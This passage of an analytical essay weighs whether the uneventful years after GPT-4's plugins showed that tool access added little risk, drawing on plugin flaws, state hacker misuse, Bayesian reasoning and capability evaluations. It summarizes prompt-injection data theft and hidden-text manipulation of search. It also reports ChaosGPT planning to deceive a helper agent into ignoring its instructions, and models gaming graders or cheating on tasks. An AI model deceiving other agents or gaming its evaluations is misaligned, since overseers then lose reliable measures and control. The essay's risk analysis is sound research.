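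Unlike most critics of tool access, Greshake and colleagues were warning about models that already existed. They considered the attacks already practical, and Rehberger's demonstration confirmed this. They also thought the attacks might do immediate harm to users, but there is hardly any evidence of such harm in 2023 or 2024.

### Flaws in the plugins and their logins

In June and July 2023, Iqbal and colleagues examined plugins instead of the model. They read the files of the 268 plugins in their collection, then installed and tried out those that looked usable for an attack, but they mounted no attacks themselves. They found 37 plugins that could manipulate users, 35 that could harvest users' data and 27 that could help someone hijack a user's account with another service.

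These counts combine problems of very different severity. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys, which a dishonest developer could have used to take over the machines. PDF Exporter sent the text of conversations, including login details that the researchers had entered as a test, to its developer's server. Other problems were less serious. A plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions made ChatGPT reply only in English, even when nobody was using the plugin. Expedia's plugin told ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use it for travel questions, which is a questionable business practice but not much of a danger.

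Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but had decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the risk extended to users and plugins. At least one plugin developer had also told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and according to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI did not fix it.

The most serious login flaws became public only when plugins were about to close. In March 2024 Salt Security (2024), a company that sells protection for APIs, announced that its researchers had found three kinds:

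- **Installation.** When a user added a plugin, ChatGPT fetched an approval code from the plugin's website. An attacker could send a victim the code for a malicious plugin instead, and ChatGPT would install it on the victim's account. The plugin could then receive messages that the victim typed.
- **PluginLab.** Developers used this toolkit to build plugins, and it did not properly check who was asking for access. An attacker could enter another person's user ID and get a code to act as that person. With AskTheCode, a plugin for GitHub, this could expose the victim's private code. The victim did not have to click on anything, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*.
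- **Redirects.** Several plugins did not check where a login code was going. An attacker could send a link that directed the code to the attacker's own server.

OpenAI and the developers fixed all of these vulnerabilities, and Salt found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* that exploitation was possible "but very theoretical", though he expected attackers to manage it eventually. Salt makes its money from this kind of problem, so it had no obvious reason to understate the danger.

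None of the three Salt flaws required anyone to fool the model. An analyst interviewed by TechTarget called redirect manipulation "a well-trod problem", and it would have worked just as well with a far weaker model behind the plugin. The flaws therefore count as a problem with connecting people's accounts to ChatGPT in a hurry, but they are weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do with tools.

### Losses that did occur

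The best-documented case of harm from tool access is the browser's display of paywalled articles. MediaPost's *OpenAI Disables Browse with Bing Beta Over Paywall Issue* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had suspended browsing because of this problem "out of an abundance of caution". The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification* noted that many tools for getting past paywalls were already available online, so ChatGPT probably added little harm.

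A more alarming incident, unrelated to plugins, happened three days before OpenAI announced them. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library OpenAI used to retrieve stored user data. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection and could go to the next person. Names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details may have been visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that other users actually saw the data of extremely few people. The harm was limited, and any website with the same bug could have caused it.

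People also confuse other events with tool access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 657* concerns account security, specifically the alleged takeover of a user's ChatGPT account, which exposed private conversations and login details. Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, two agent programs from the spring of 2023, did give models tools, but through OpenAI's API rather than plugins.

### What the hackers were doing

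Deliberate misuse is more likely to have produced victims than researchers' demonstrations. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes what each group did. The Russian group, which Microsoft ties to military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on the country's weapons program and drafted text probably meant for phishing emails. The Iranian group also wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it controlled, and sought help with code that would escape detection. One of the Chinese groups asked for code that may have been malicious, and the model refused.

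Microsoft had not identified any significant attack that used the models it was monitoring closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models gave state-affiliated groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. A post with the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum instead took these facts as tangible evidence of risks that people in AI safety had long warned about.

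Both readings are reasonable, since the hackers and their intentions were real. But most of what they did was translation, research, debugging and writing, which a model can do without tools. Some of the research may have used ChatGPT's browser, although neither company singled it out. If one of the phishing emails deceived someone, the harm would still come mainly from the model's ability to write rather than its access to the web.

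OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), similarly found that propaganda campaigns had not significantly enlarged their audiences by using OpenAI's services. Well after GPT-4, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described most malicious use as producing text, code and media, with people in charge of the operations.

### What the incident databases contain

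Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI, but their lists are of limited help in settling the question because the organizations disagree about what counts as an incident.

AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* mostly lists incidents involving what the chatbot told people. They include invented citations, filters that users got around, and, in cases from 2025 and 2026, conversations that preceded suicides. The cases involving suicide are far graver than anything in the record of plugins, but they concern conversation rather than a model acting through other software. The database also lists the March 2023 leak as *Incident 516*.

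MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, keeps a catalog of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. A 2023 entry, "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak", describes the same kind of attack as Rehberger's. An entry does not imply that there was a victim, because the case studies come from both real attacks and realistic exercises, as MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains.

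The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to classify them. An "incident" is supposed to involve actual harm, and a "hazard" only plausible harm. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) lists the Salt findings as an incident, although Salt found no sign of exploitation. Of the 18 articles on the page, the software classified 11 as incidents, 6 as hazards and 1 as background information. In at least three cases, its explanation treated the flaws as already exploited. A count of OECD incidents would therefore include the plugin flaws, although nobody has shown that they caused harm.

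That makes it hard to judge the one entry that may describe a victim of ChatGPT's tools. OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024) covers research from December 2024 showing that hidden text on a website could make ChatGPT's search feature return falsely positive reviews or malicious code. According to the AI-written explanation, the harmful output also included "code that led to a financial scam". If somebody lost money because ChatGPT's search picked up poisoned code, this would be a limited harm from tool access, though clearer than the paywalled articles. But given the monitor's mistakes about Salt, the explanation is weak evidence that the code came through search.

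### What could have gone unseen

Most people examining ChatGPT's tools in these years were looking for flaws rather than victims. Rehberger, the academics and Salt could show that an attack worked, and publishing it brought them attention or customers, but they could not tell whether someone else had already used it. OpenAI had the most complete view because ChatGPT handled nearly all the traffic between users and plugins, while each developer could see only what reached its own servers.

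OpenAI had more reason to publicize catching foreign hackers, which made it look vigilant, than to disclose a theft through its own plugin system, which would have been embarrassing. To its credit, it published a detailed account of the March 2023 leak within days. But in February 2024 it admitted that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. The search that found the five hacking groups began with computers and accounts that Microsoft had already linked to known attackers, so it was poorly suited to finding an unknown criminal using a malicious web page.

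Victims might not have noticed the theft either. In Rehberger's demonstration, ChatGPT printed a message saying that the injection had succeeded. A real thief would leave that message out, so the user would notice only that the web summary was missing. If the stolen email led to fraud weeks later, the victim would have little reason to suspect ChatGPT.

To use invented numbers, suppose criminals stole data through plugins 20 times, and each theft had a 5% chance that someone would notice it, trace it to a plugin and report it publicly. The chance of no public report would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There could therefore have been a modest number of victims even though none are known.

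The uneventful aftermath is also compatible with attackers not having bothered. In June 2023 Willison relayed Sam Altman's remark that plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning strong demand. Willison himself used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin worth keeping. A thief who wanted to read strangers' email had many better targets than the few people who had connected theirs to ChatGPT. If so, low use partly explains why little happened, and the same flaws could have done more damage in a popular product.

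Serious harm would have been much harder to miss. But even if a single event on that scale had a 90% chance of coming to light, the chance of linking it to ChatGPT's tools might be lower, because investigators could uncover a large attack and even identify the attackers without learning that the tools had helped.

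## Did plugins add risk beyond what developers could already do?

How much risk plugins added depends on what people could have done without them, so even a complete record of harm done through plugins would not measure it. By March 2023, programmers could already do a great deal through OpenAI's API. OpenAI mentioned in the launch announcement that many developers were experimenting with ideas similar to plugins.

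In *GPT-4 Plugs In*, Zvi Mowshowitz mocked OpenAI's safety claims but argued that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger existed before plugins. A developer could already call GPT-4 from any Python program and feed the results back to the model in a loop. On this view, plugins saved people effort but gave GPT-4 no new powers. Programmers had also written code that let other models, including Anthropic's Claude, use the same plugins.

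The best evidence for his argument came a week before the plugin launch. On 16 March 2023, LangChain (2023), which makes a toolkit for building software around language models, announced a connection to Zapier. A developer with a key from Zapier could use four lines of code to connect a model to more than 5,000 apps and 20,000 actions. In the demonstration, an agent summarized the latest email from the developer's bank and posted the summary to a Slack channel. The sample code did not specify GPT-4, which had been released two days earlier, but the connection already offered most of what alarmed people about ChatGPT's Zapier plugin.

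Fewer developers could connect GPT-4 to outside services themselves than the argument suggests, because the GPT-4 API had a waitlist. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, millions of developers had requested access since March, but the company didn't open it to all existing paying API customers until 6 July. ChatGPT Plus subscribers began receiving plugins eight weeks earlier. Many programmers could therefore connect GPT-4 to outside services through ChatGPT before they could do it themselves, although they could already build such connections with the weaker GPT-3.5.

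### More users and more connections

Zvi listed several ways plugins might still add risk. They gave tool access to people who could not program, and made those people more likely to trust it. One of his readers added that an official product gives the impression that somebody competent has checked it. The reader also thought that people who have to build the connection themselves are likely to have the time and skill to consider whether it is wise.

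Plugins also gave companies a stronger reason to build connections, since each one could reach ChatGPT's subscribers. Zvi reported that more than 80 unlisted plugins existed at launch, and that people could find and use them by altering a request to OpenAI's servers. Many of the plugins subscribers received in May sound innocuous. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is rolling out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus subscribers* mentions some for chess, recipes, live soccer and nutrition. Zvi's list also included bad habits, which matter mainly for later models.

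More users and more connections probably meant more accidents and more opportunities for theft. The added users and connections matter less for serious deliberate harm, because a person capable of planning a large attack can usually write a short program or find someone who will.

### Did OpenAI's training make a difference?

Zvi at first assumed that ChatGPT used plugins purely by following written instructions, which any developer could imitate. A commenter called this "straight misinformation", arguing that OpenAI had trained the model to use tools and that users could not train GPT-4 this way. The commenter said that a model working only from a tool's description would keep making the same mistakes, which training could correct. They expected training to bring a large improvement, probably extending to tools in general.

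Zvi corrected the post to say that plugins were "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives", partly because a trained model needs less explanation and gets confused less often. He still doubted that they were a large change from what people could have achieved with good instructions and some trial and error.

The evidence at the time was thin. Wolfram (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* that ChatGPT had "been taught when to reach out to the Wolfram plugin", which his company had built. The commenter also quoted OpenAI's description of "an experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins". Neither source explained how the training worked or how much it helped.

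Wolfram's own examples suggest that the training had not helped enough. ChatGPT guessed that a string of letters was a DNA sequence, but it did not send the string to the plugin until the user added "Use Wolfram". The plugin's instructions prohibited a certain style of variable name in capital letters, but the model sometimes used that style anyway. The commenter also overstated the effect of training by suggesting that the model would not need to read plugin descriptions, which ChatGPT's software still put into its context.

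Within three months, developers had something similar to whatever advantage the training gave ChatGPT. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced API versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognize when a request needed a tool and to format the call correctly. OpenAI later reported a "significant improvement" in GPT-4's ability to do this. According to a comment on *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a LessWrong post, the team behind the agent program Auto-GPT also found the new version more accurate and reliable. Neither report gives figures, but they suggest that the commenter was right about training and that Zvi had underrated it.

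From then on, the API was arguably the riskier way to give GPT-4 tools. As *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* pointed out, the safeguards for plugins did not apply to the API, and nobody checked which tools developers connected. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before sending an email, posting online or buying something, but following this advice was optional. Anyone who used ChatGPT's plugins instead of building an agent may have ended up with a safer system.

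### What happened with Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Programmers could also give models tools without plugins, and in the spring of 2023 thousands of people could watch the results. Auto-GPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, used the API to turn GPT-4 into an agent. After a user set some goals, the program had GPT-4 list tasks, carried them out one at a time, and saved the results so that the model could revise the list. It could search the web, store files and start further copies of the model. Within weeks it was the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

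By default, the program required the user to approve each action (*Auto-GPT*, 2023). A "continuous mode", which the documentation called "potentially dangerous", removed this step. There was also a mode for people who only had access to GPT-3.5. The developers warned that the program might perform poorly in complex business situations, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

Few people had results to share. In April, Zvi asked in *On AutoGPT* what the program had accomplished and answered, "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He immediately conceded this was not quite fair, since some users found it handy for market research. But it strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. He judged it harmless for the time being and was glad people were building agents early, because otherwise highly capable agents would appear suddenly later.

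ChaosGPT was a modified Auto-GPT whose user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It ran in continuous mode. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what it did:

1. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961.
2. It started a GPT-3.5 agent to help with the research. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace.
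3. It produced a plan to deceive the helper into ignoring its instructions, which failed, and went back to searching Google by itself.
4. It posted on Twitter to win followers.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, so it may not be evidence about GPT-4. By the time of the article, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

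Programs like Auto-GPT had the web and other tools without any plugin, which confirms Zvi's main point. Their failures also suggest that they weren't held back by a lack of access. Auto-GPT would still have got stuck in loops if it had been able to use the OpenTable plugin. Plugins probably added very little risk for long tasks that a model had to plan by itself.

But some of the failures may have come from poor tool use, such as trying to call tools that did not exist, and the June training reduced such errors. ChaosGPT was also a single run by someone who seems to have wanted an entertaining video. A skilled criminal would have given the program better instructions and done the difficult parts personally.

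The programs are an even poorer guide to theft, because a model can be very bad at running a business for a week and may still be able to forward an email. Rehberger's email attack needed only a few tool calls in a row, and the attacker had written the plan in advance.

### The Zapier objection

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) contrasted the code interpreter's lack of internet access with the Zapier plugin, through which ChatGPT could carry out "over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps". (LangChain had counted 20,000 actions a week earlier, and it is unclear why the figures differ.)

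ChatGPT could send emails through Zapier, which is a good objection to the idea that the sandbox kept it away from the outside world. OpenAI could answer that sending an email is a much narrower power than running any program. One person who replied to davidad doubted that the difference would last, and gave a 40% chance that someone would find a way to run code within a couple of weeks. Some other plugins did turn out to allow running code.

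The figure of 50,000 overstates the danger to any one user because it counts every action in Zapier's catalog. LangChain explained that users chose which actions to make available to a model. According to Zapier's undated help page *Create AI actions within an AI app*, the user normally sees a preview before an action runs, although some AI apps allow people to skip it. Still, an attacker would need only one suitable action to read someone's email.

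Another reply to davidad asked what the plugin enabled that "wasn't already possible with the API". For a programmer, it enabled almost nothing new. LangChain's agent could already access a private account, read text that strangers might have written, and act on what it read. ChatGPT offered this combination in a product for ordinary subscribers, most of whom could not have built such an agent or judged whether it was safe. Rehberger's attack relied on all three capabilities.

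A shared product is also an easier target. Homemade agents differ, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. With ChatGPT, the same malicious page could work on everyone who had enabled the same plugins. Plugins therefore probably added some risk of limited harm, such as stolen email, even if they added little risk of serious harm.

### Low added risk on a high baseline

A small added risk can sit on top of a large one. The numbers in this table are invented.

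| Available access | Chance of serious harm in a year | Chance of a quiet year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Chat and API | 5% | 95% |
| Chat, API and plugins | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Here plugins add only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, so someone who said in March 2023 that they made little difference would have been right. But the total risk is 5.1% a year, about 98% of which would exist without plugins. At that rate, the chance of serious harm over ten years would be about 41%.

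We would learn almost nothing from a quiet year about how much risk the plugins added. If they raised the year's risk from 5% to 5.1%, the chance of a quiet year would fall only from 95% to 94.9%. Even if they doubled the risk to 10%, that chance would still be 90%. Someone who began by considering these two increases equally likely would, after a quiet year, be only 51% confident in the smaller one.

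The table also shows that the added risk depends on the baseline. Plugins add 0.1 points compared with the API, while tool access adds 5 points compared with a chatbot without tools, nearly all of it through the API. Zvi was comparing plugins with the API. Hilton and Christiano had argued about whether to let a model use the web at all, so his answer does not apply to their claim. Their baseline has no tools, so Auto-GPT and LangChain's Zapier agent count toward the added risk.

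The API argument is also a weak excuse for OpenAI, which ran the API and had decided who could use it. If existing risk is a good enough defense, a company can justify almost any release by pointing to something risky it has already released.

The quiet aftermath is some evidence about the total risk from plugins and the API, since people were using both at the same time and no serious harm is known from either. Plugins cannot have added more risk than the total, so strong evidence that the total was low would also show that plugins added little. But Zvi's argument did not depend on the quiet aftermath. It was as strong in March 2023 as two years later, and it would have held even after a disaster, provided that the people responsible had used the API.

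## Was GPT-4 capable enough for a quiet aftermath to count as a test?

The aftermath could have counted against Hilton and Christiano's views more than Zvi's, because serious harm through any tool, whether a plugin or a homemade agent, would have been evidence against them. The more likely such harm would have been if they were wrong, the more its absence supports them. That likelihood depends on what GPT-4 could do.

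### The case for vindication

Neither of them seems to have claimed publicly that events proved him right, and no one else seems to have argued it at length. The case for vindication is therefore a reconstruction from what the two wrote beforehand and what happened afterward.

The timing favors counting the quiet aftermath as a test, because Nakano and colleagues, Hilton and Christiano all made their claims before GPT-4 came out and so could not adjust them to fit the result.

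Conditions were also much less controlled than those the WebGPT paper described. By the summer of 2023, people had connected a far stronger model than WebGPT to email accounts, code repositories and thousands of other services, and strangers could feed it instructions by writing them on a web page. Programmers could run it in a loop without ChatGPT's safeguards. Government-linked hackers had accounts with OpenAI. If letting a language model use the web were dangerous in itself, the danger had a good opportunity to appear under these conditions.

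Besides the lack of a disaster, some events support the case. Hilton had predicted that early use would reveal problems with little harm, and Rehberger's email demonstration did lead Zapier to add a confirmation step. But this was only a partial success, because the underlying weakness had not been fixed. Researchers could still steer ChatGPT's search feature with hidden text in December 2024.

Defenders can also ask the critics what would have changed their minds, since a worry isn't much of a forecast if uneventful years never count against it.

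These points are fair, but the argument still depends mostly on inferring that the low-added-risk view is right because no serious harm occurred. That inference can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on which rival view it is meant to rule out.

### How far a quiet period should move anyone

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two competing views, it takes this form:

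odds after = odds before × P(quiet | low-risk view) ÷ P(quiet | rival view)

P(quiet | low-risk view) is the chance of a quiet period if the low-risk view is correct. A quiet period favors that view only to the extent that quiet would be less likely if the rival view were correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4 with tools had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm over the period on the low-risk view, and a 90% chance on an alarmed rival view. The chance of quiet would then be 99.9% on the low-risk view and 10% on the rival view. Someone who started at 50% for each would end up about 91% confident in the low-risk view after a quiet period, because quiet was about 10 times as likely on that view.

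Now suppose that, under the rival view, serious harm is likely only from stronger models and GPT-4 has a 1% chance of causing it. The ratio is then 99.9/99, or about 1.009, so a quiet aftermath raises confidence in the low-risk view from 50% to 50.2%.

| Chance of serious harm from GPT-4 on the rival view | Chance of a quiet period on the rival view | Confidence in the low-risk view afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
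| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 50.2% |

The undecided person would need about 250 independent quiet periods in a row to become 91% confident that the rival view in the bottom row is wrong.

Habryka and most of the critics of 2023 belong near the bottom of the table, because they were concerned about later models. A few people sounded more alarmed about GPT-4 itself, so suppose someone starts with 45% on the low-risk view, 10% on the view that GPT-4 with tools was very dangerous, and 45% on the view that only stronger models would be. After a quiet period, those probabilities become 49.7%, 1.1% and 49.2%.

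In this example, the quiet period has nearly eliminated the idea that GPT-4 was very dangerous. But the confidence lost by that idea has gone almost equally to the low-risk view and its more serious rival, and the dispute between them is no closer to being settled.

### Why millions of chats are not millions of tests

One could respond that a year with ChatGPT's tools was millions of trials, one for each conversation. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

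If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if *p* were larger than about 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, failed all 100 trials on a set of tasks related to copying itself, such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented cloud account. By the rule of three, its true success rate on those tasks was probably below 3%. It also failed all ten trials on some machine learning tasks, where the limit is about 30% by the same rule, or 26% by exact calculation, because the rule is less accurate for small samples. A few runs passed the automatic grader but were counted as failures after people read them and found that the model had not done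 the task. In one case, it had started a web server that looked right but had no language model behind it.

When the rule is applied to ChatGPT, even a very low limit on the rate of harm per conversation can allow many serious harms a year, because people have so many conversations. Suppose people had 100 million conversations in which the model used a tool, and none led to serious harm. The rule would put the rate below 3 in 100 million per conversation. If people then had a billion such conversations a year, a rate just under that limit would produce almost 30 cases of serious harm a year.

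A worse problem is that the rule requires independent trials that sample the relevant danger. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, faces a similar problem when it tries to show that a model is reliable. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) explained that showing 99% reliability would take about 300 tasks of each length, which agrees with the rule, since 3/300 is 1%. But the tasks would have to be "highly diverse", or the sample might miss the kind of task that the model fails in real use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because errors in the test would otherwise look like errors by the model. Nobody has checked ChatGPT conversations to anything like that standard.

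A single model's repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. We would learn nothing about the tasks it always fails by running it again on a task it always passes.

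The same goes for ChatGPT. Most people who used the OpenTable plugin were booking restaurants, and even ten million bookings would not test what the model might do for a skilled attacker with a good plan and the right tools. If serious harm requires a rare combination of user, tools and target, only the times that combination came up count as trials, and there may have been none.

For a claim about tool access in general, each model counts as one trial, and only a handful of widely used models had tools in 2023. If there were three, and all were harmless, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of models that are dangerous with tools at 100%, which excludes nothing. The exact calculation gives 63%, so three harmless models are compatible with more than half of all models being dangerous with tools. Even that limit is too favorable to the low-risk view, because it treats the three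 as a random sample of models, when they were early ones and weaker than those that came later.

### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

Direct tests of GPT-4's abilities can settle more than the number of chats can. Before GPT-4's release, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, began testing whether the model could keep itself running and spread without human help. The team later became METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which Christiano co-wrote, gave the full account.

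They called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system that has it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and switch to another approach when a plan fails. They did not require the system to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the weights could leak or a human could steal them.

The team built four agents, three on GPT-4 (one of them on a pre-release version) and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent worked in a loop, much as Auto-GPT did. Scaffolding software around the model carried out its chosen actions on a computer set up for the test. All four could run commands there, and three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model.

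Human overseers checked any action that would affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the result. They also overrode refusals, because the team was measuring what the agents could do. If a model wrote that it could not complete a task, an overseer replaced the sentence with a promise to make a plan, and the model usually continued.

The four agents each attempted 12 tasks once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a usable Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server.

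The agents' failures were often basic. One GPT-4 agent had to obtain a Harvard student's login details by phishing, with the student's consent. It took more than a hundred actions:

- It researched a different person with the same name and wrote a polite invitation based on that person's interests.
- It built a fake Harvard login page from its own written summary of the real one, and the result would have fooled nobody.
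- It tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address, although the team had given it a real one.
- A security check stopped it at one hosting company, and at another it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page.

The Claude agent was asked to make sure its own program would always restart after a crash, but it wrote a command that would have shut the program down.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than real replication. A model that could replicate by itself should have completed most or all of them, so GPT-4's failure on two-thirds is good evidence that it was far from being able to do so. They concluded that casual users were highly unlikely to get these models close to replicating without fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

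The finding also makes the quiet aftermath less informative. If tests had already shown that GPT-4 could not rent a server and keep itself running there, a year in which it didn't do so was to be expected.

### What ARC's test could have missed

The team said that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". None of its agents were fine-tuned, and its GPT-4 agents did not use the versions of the model that supported plugins, which might have been better at using tools.

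WebGPT shows how much training can matter. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to use a browser's commands. Raters then preferred the best version's answers, each picked from 64 attempts, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Testing GPT-3 without this training would have badly underestimated what it could do. ARC's results show a small sign of the same effect. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version, although OpenAI's training in between was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replication.

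The team also did very few runs. Even if the four attempts at the phishing task had been independent, four failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 53%. The team set the model to produce its most likely output each time, so repeating the runs would have added little. The consistent failures across eight tasks are more convincing than the result on any one of them.

Tests on websites suggest how much scaffolding might also have helped. *WebArena* (Zhou et al., 2023) used working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a platform for software projects. It set 812 tasks and used software to check whether the agent achieved each one. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people.

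But GPT-4 could score higher than 14%. *WebOperator* (2025) lists later results on the same tasks, in which GPT-4 scored 15.0% with one agent program and 35.5% with another. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, reached 45.7% with a third. Much of GPT-4's early poor performance therefore came from the software around it. ARC's agents used simple scaffolding from the same period, so their scores probably also understate what GPT-4 could do, though more than doubling a score on web tasks is still far from surviving alone on the internet.

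### The hacking result

The test that counts most against the view that GPT-4 was weak came a year after the plugin launch. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 security flaws in real software. All were "one-day" flaws, which are already public but which some users may not have patched yet. Given the official description of each flaw, a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5, the open-source models they tested and two common security scanners exploited none.

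With only 15 flaws tested, the true success rate could be from about 60% to 98%. Still, GPT-4 had a real ability to do damage, and the descriptions it needed are public. That ability also depends on tools, since a model confined to a chat window can explain an attack, but the user has to carry it out.

GPT-4 was too weak to run an operation on its own but strong enough to help a person who already had a target and a plan. The quiet aftermath is a partial test of the harm such help could do. Some attackers presumably had the motive, descriptions of published flaws, and access to GPT-4 through the API, and no large attack that depended on it has come to light. This is only weak evidence of low added risk, because skilled attackers could exploit those flaws without GPT-4 and less skilled ones would have had to build an agent first.

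The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 matters even more for the argument. GPT-3.5 agents failed at these attacks, while GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15. Watching GPT-3.5 for longer would not have revealed what the next model could do. Kinniment and colleagues had said they knew of no evidence that the kind of behavior they tested improves smoothly as models grow. If it does not, a good record with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

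### From minutes to a work week

METR later developed a scale that can be used to roughly compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. To estimate it, METR times people on a range of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

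OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Working back from o3 at that pace gives an estimate of about nine minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. This is probably too high, because progress may have sped up in 2024, which would put earlier models further behind o3.

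The exact figure hardly matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely any harder for AI. An AI with a 5-minute horizon is therefore almost as capable as one with a 20-minute horizon, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

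The models of 2026 are far beyond that point. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 260 times nine minutes.

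This factor is uncertain. The Decoder noted that METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous set of tasks, only five of which were that long. The new set has longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are mostly estimates. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave the range as 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

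The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Dividing the 260-fold difference by 2.3 still leaves a difference of more than a hundredfold.

On messier work the gap may be much smaller. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear measures of success. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to calculate the horizon for real-world tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He put it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, far below what METR's chart would suggest. Nobody has a comparable figure for GPT-4. A large attack would probably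 combine work that has a clear measure of success, such as breaking into a computer, with messier work, such as deceiving an organization for months.

### Does the capability reply only restate the view?

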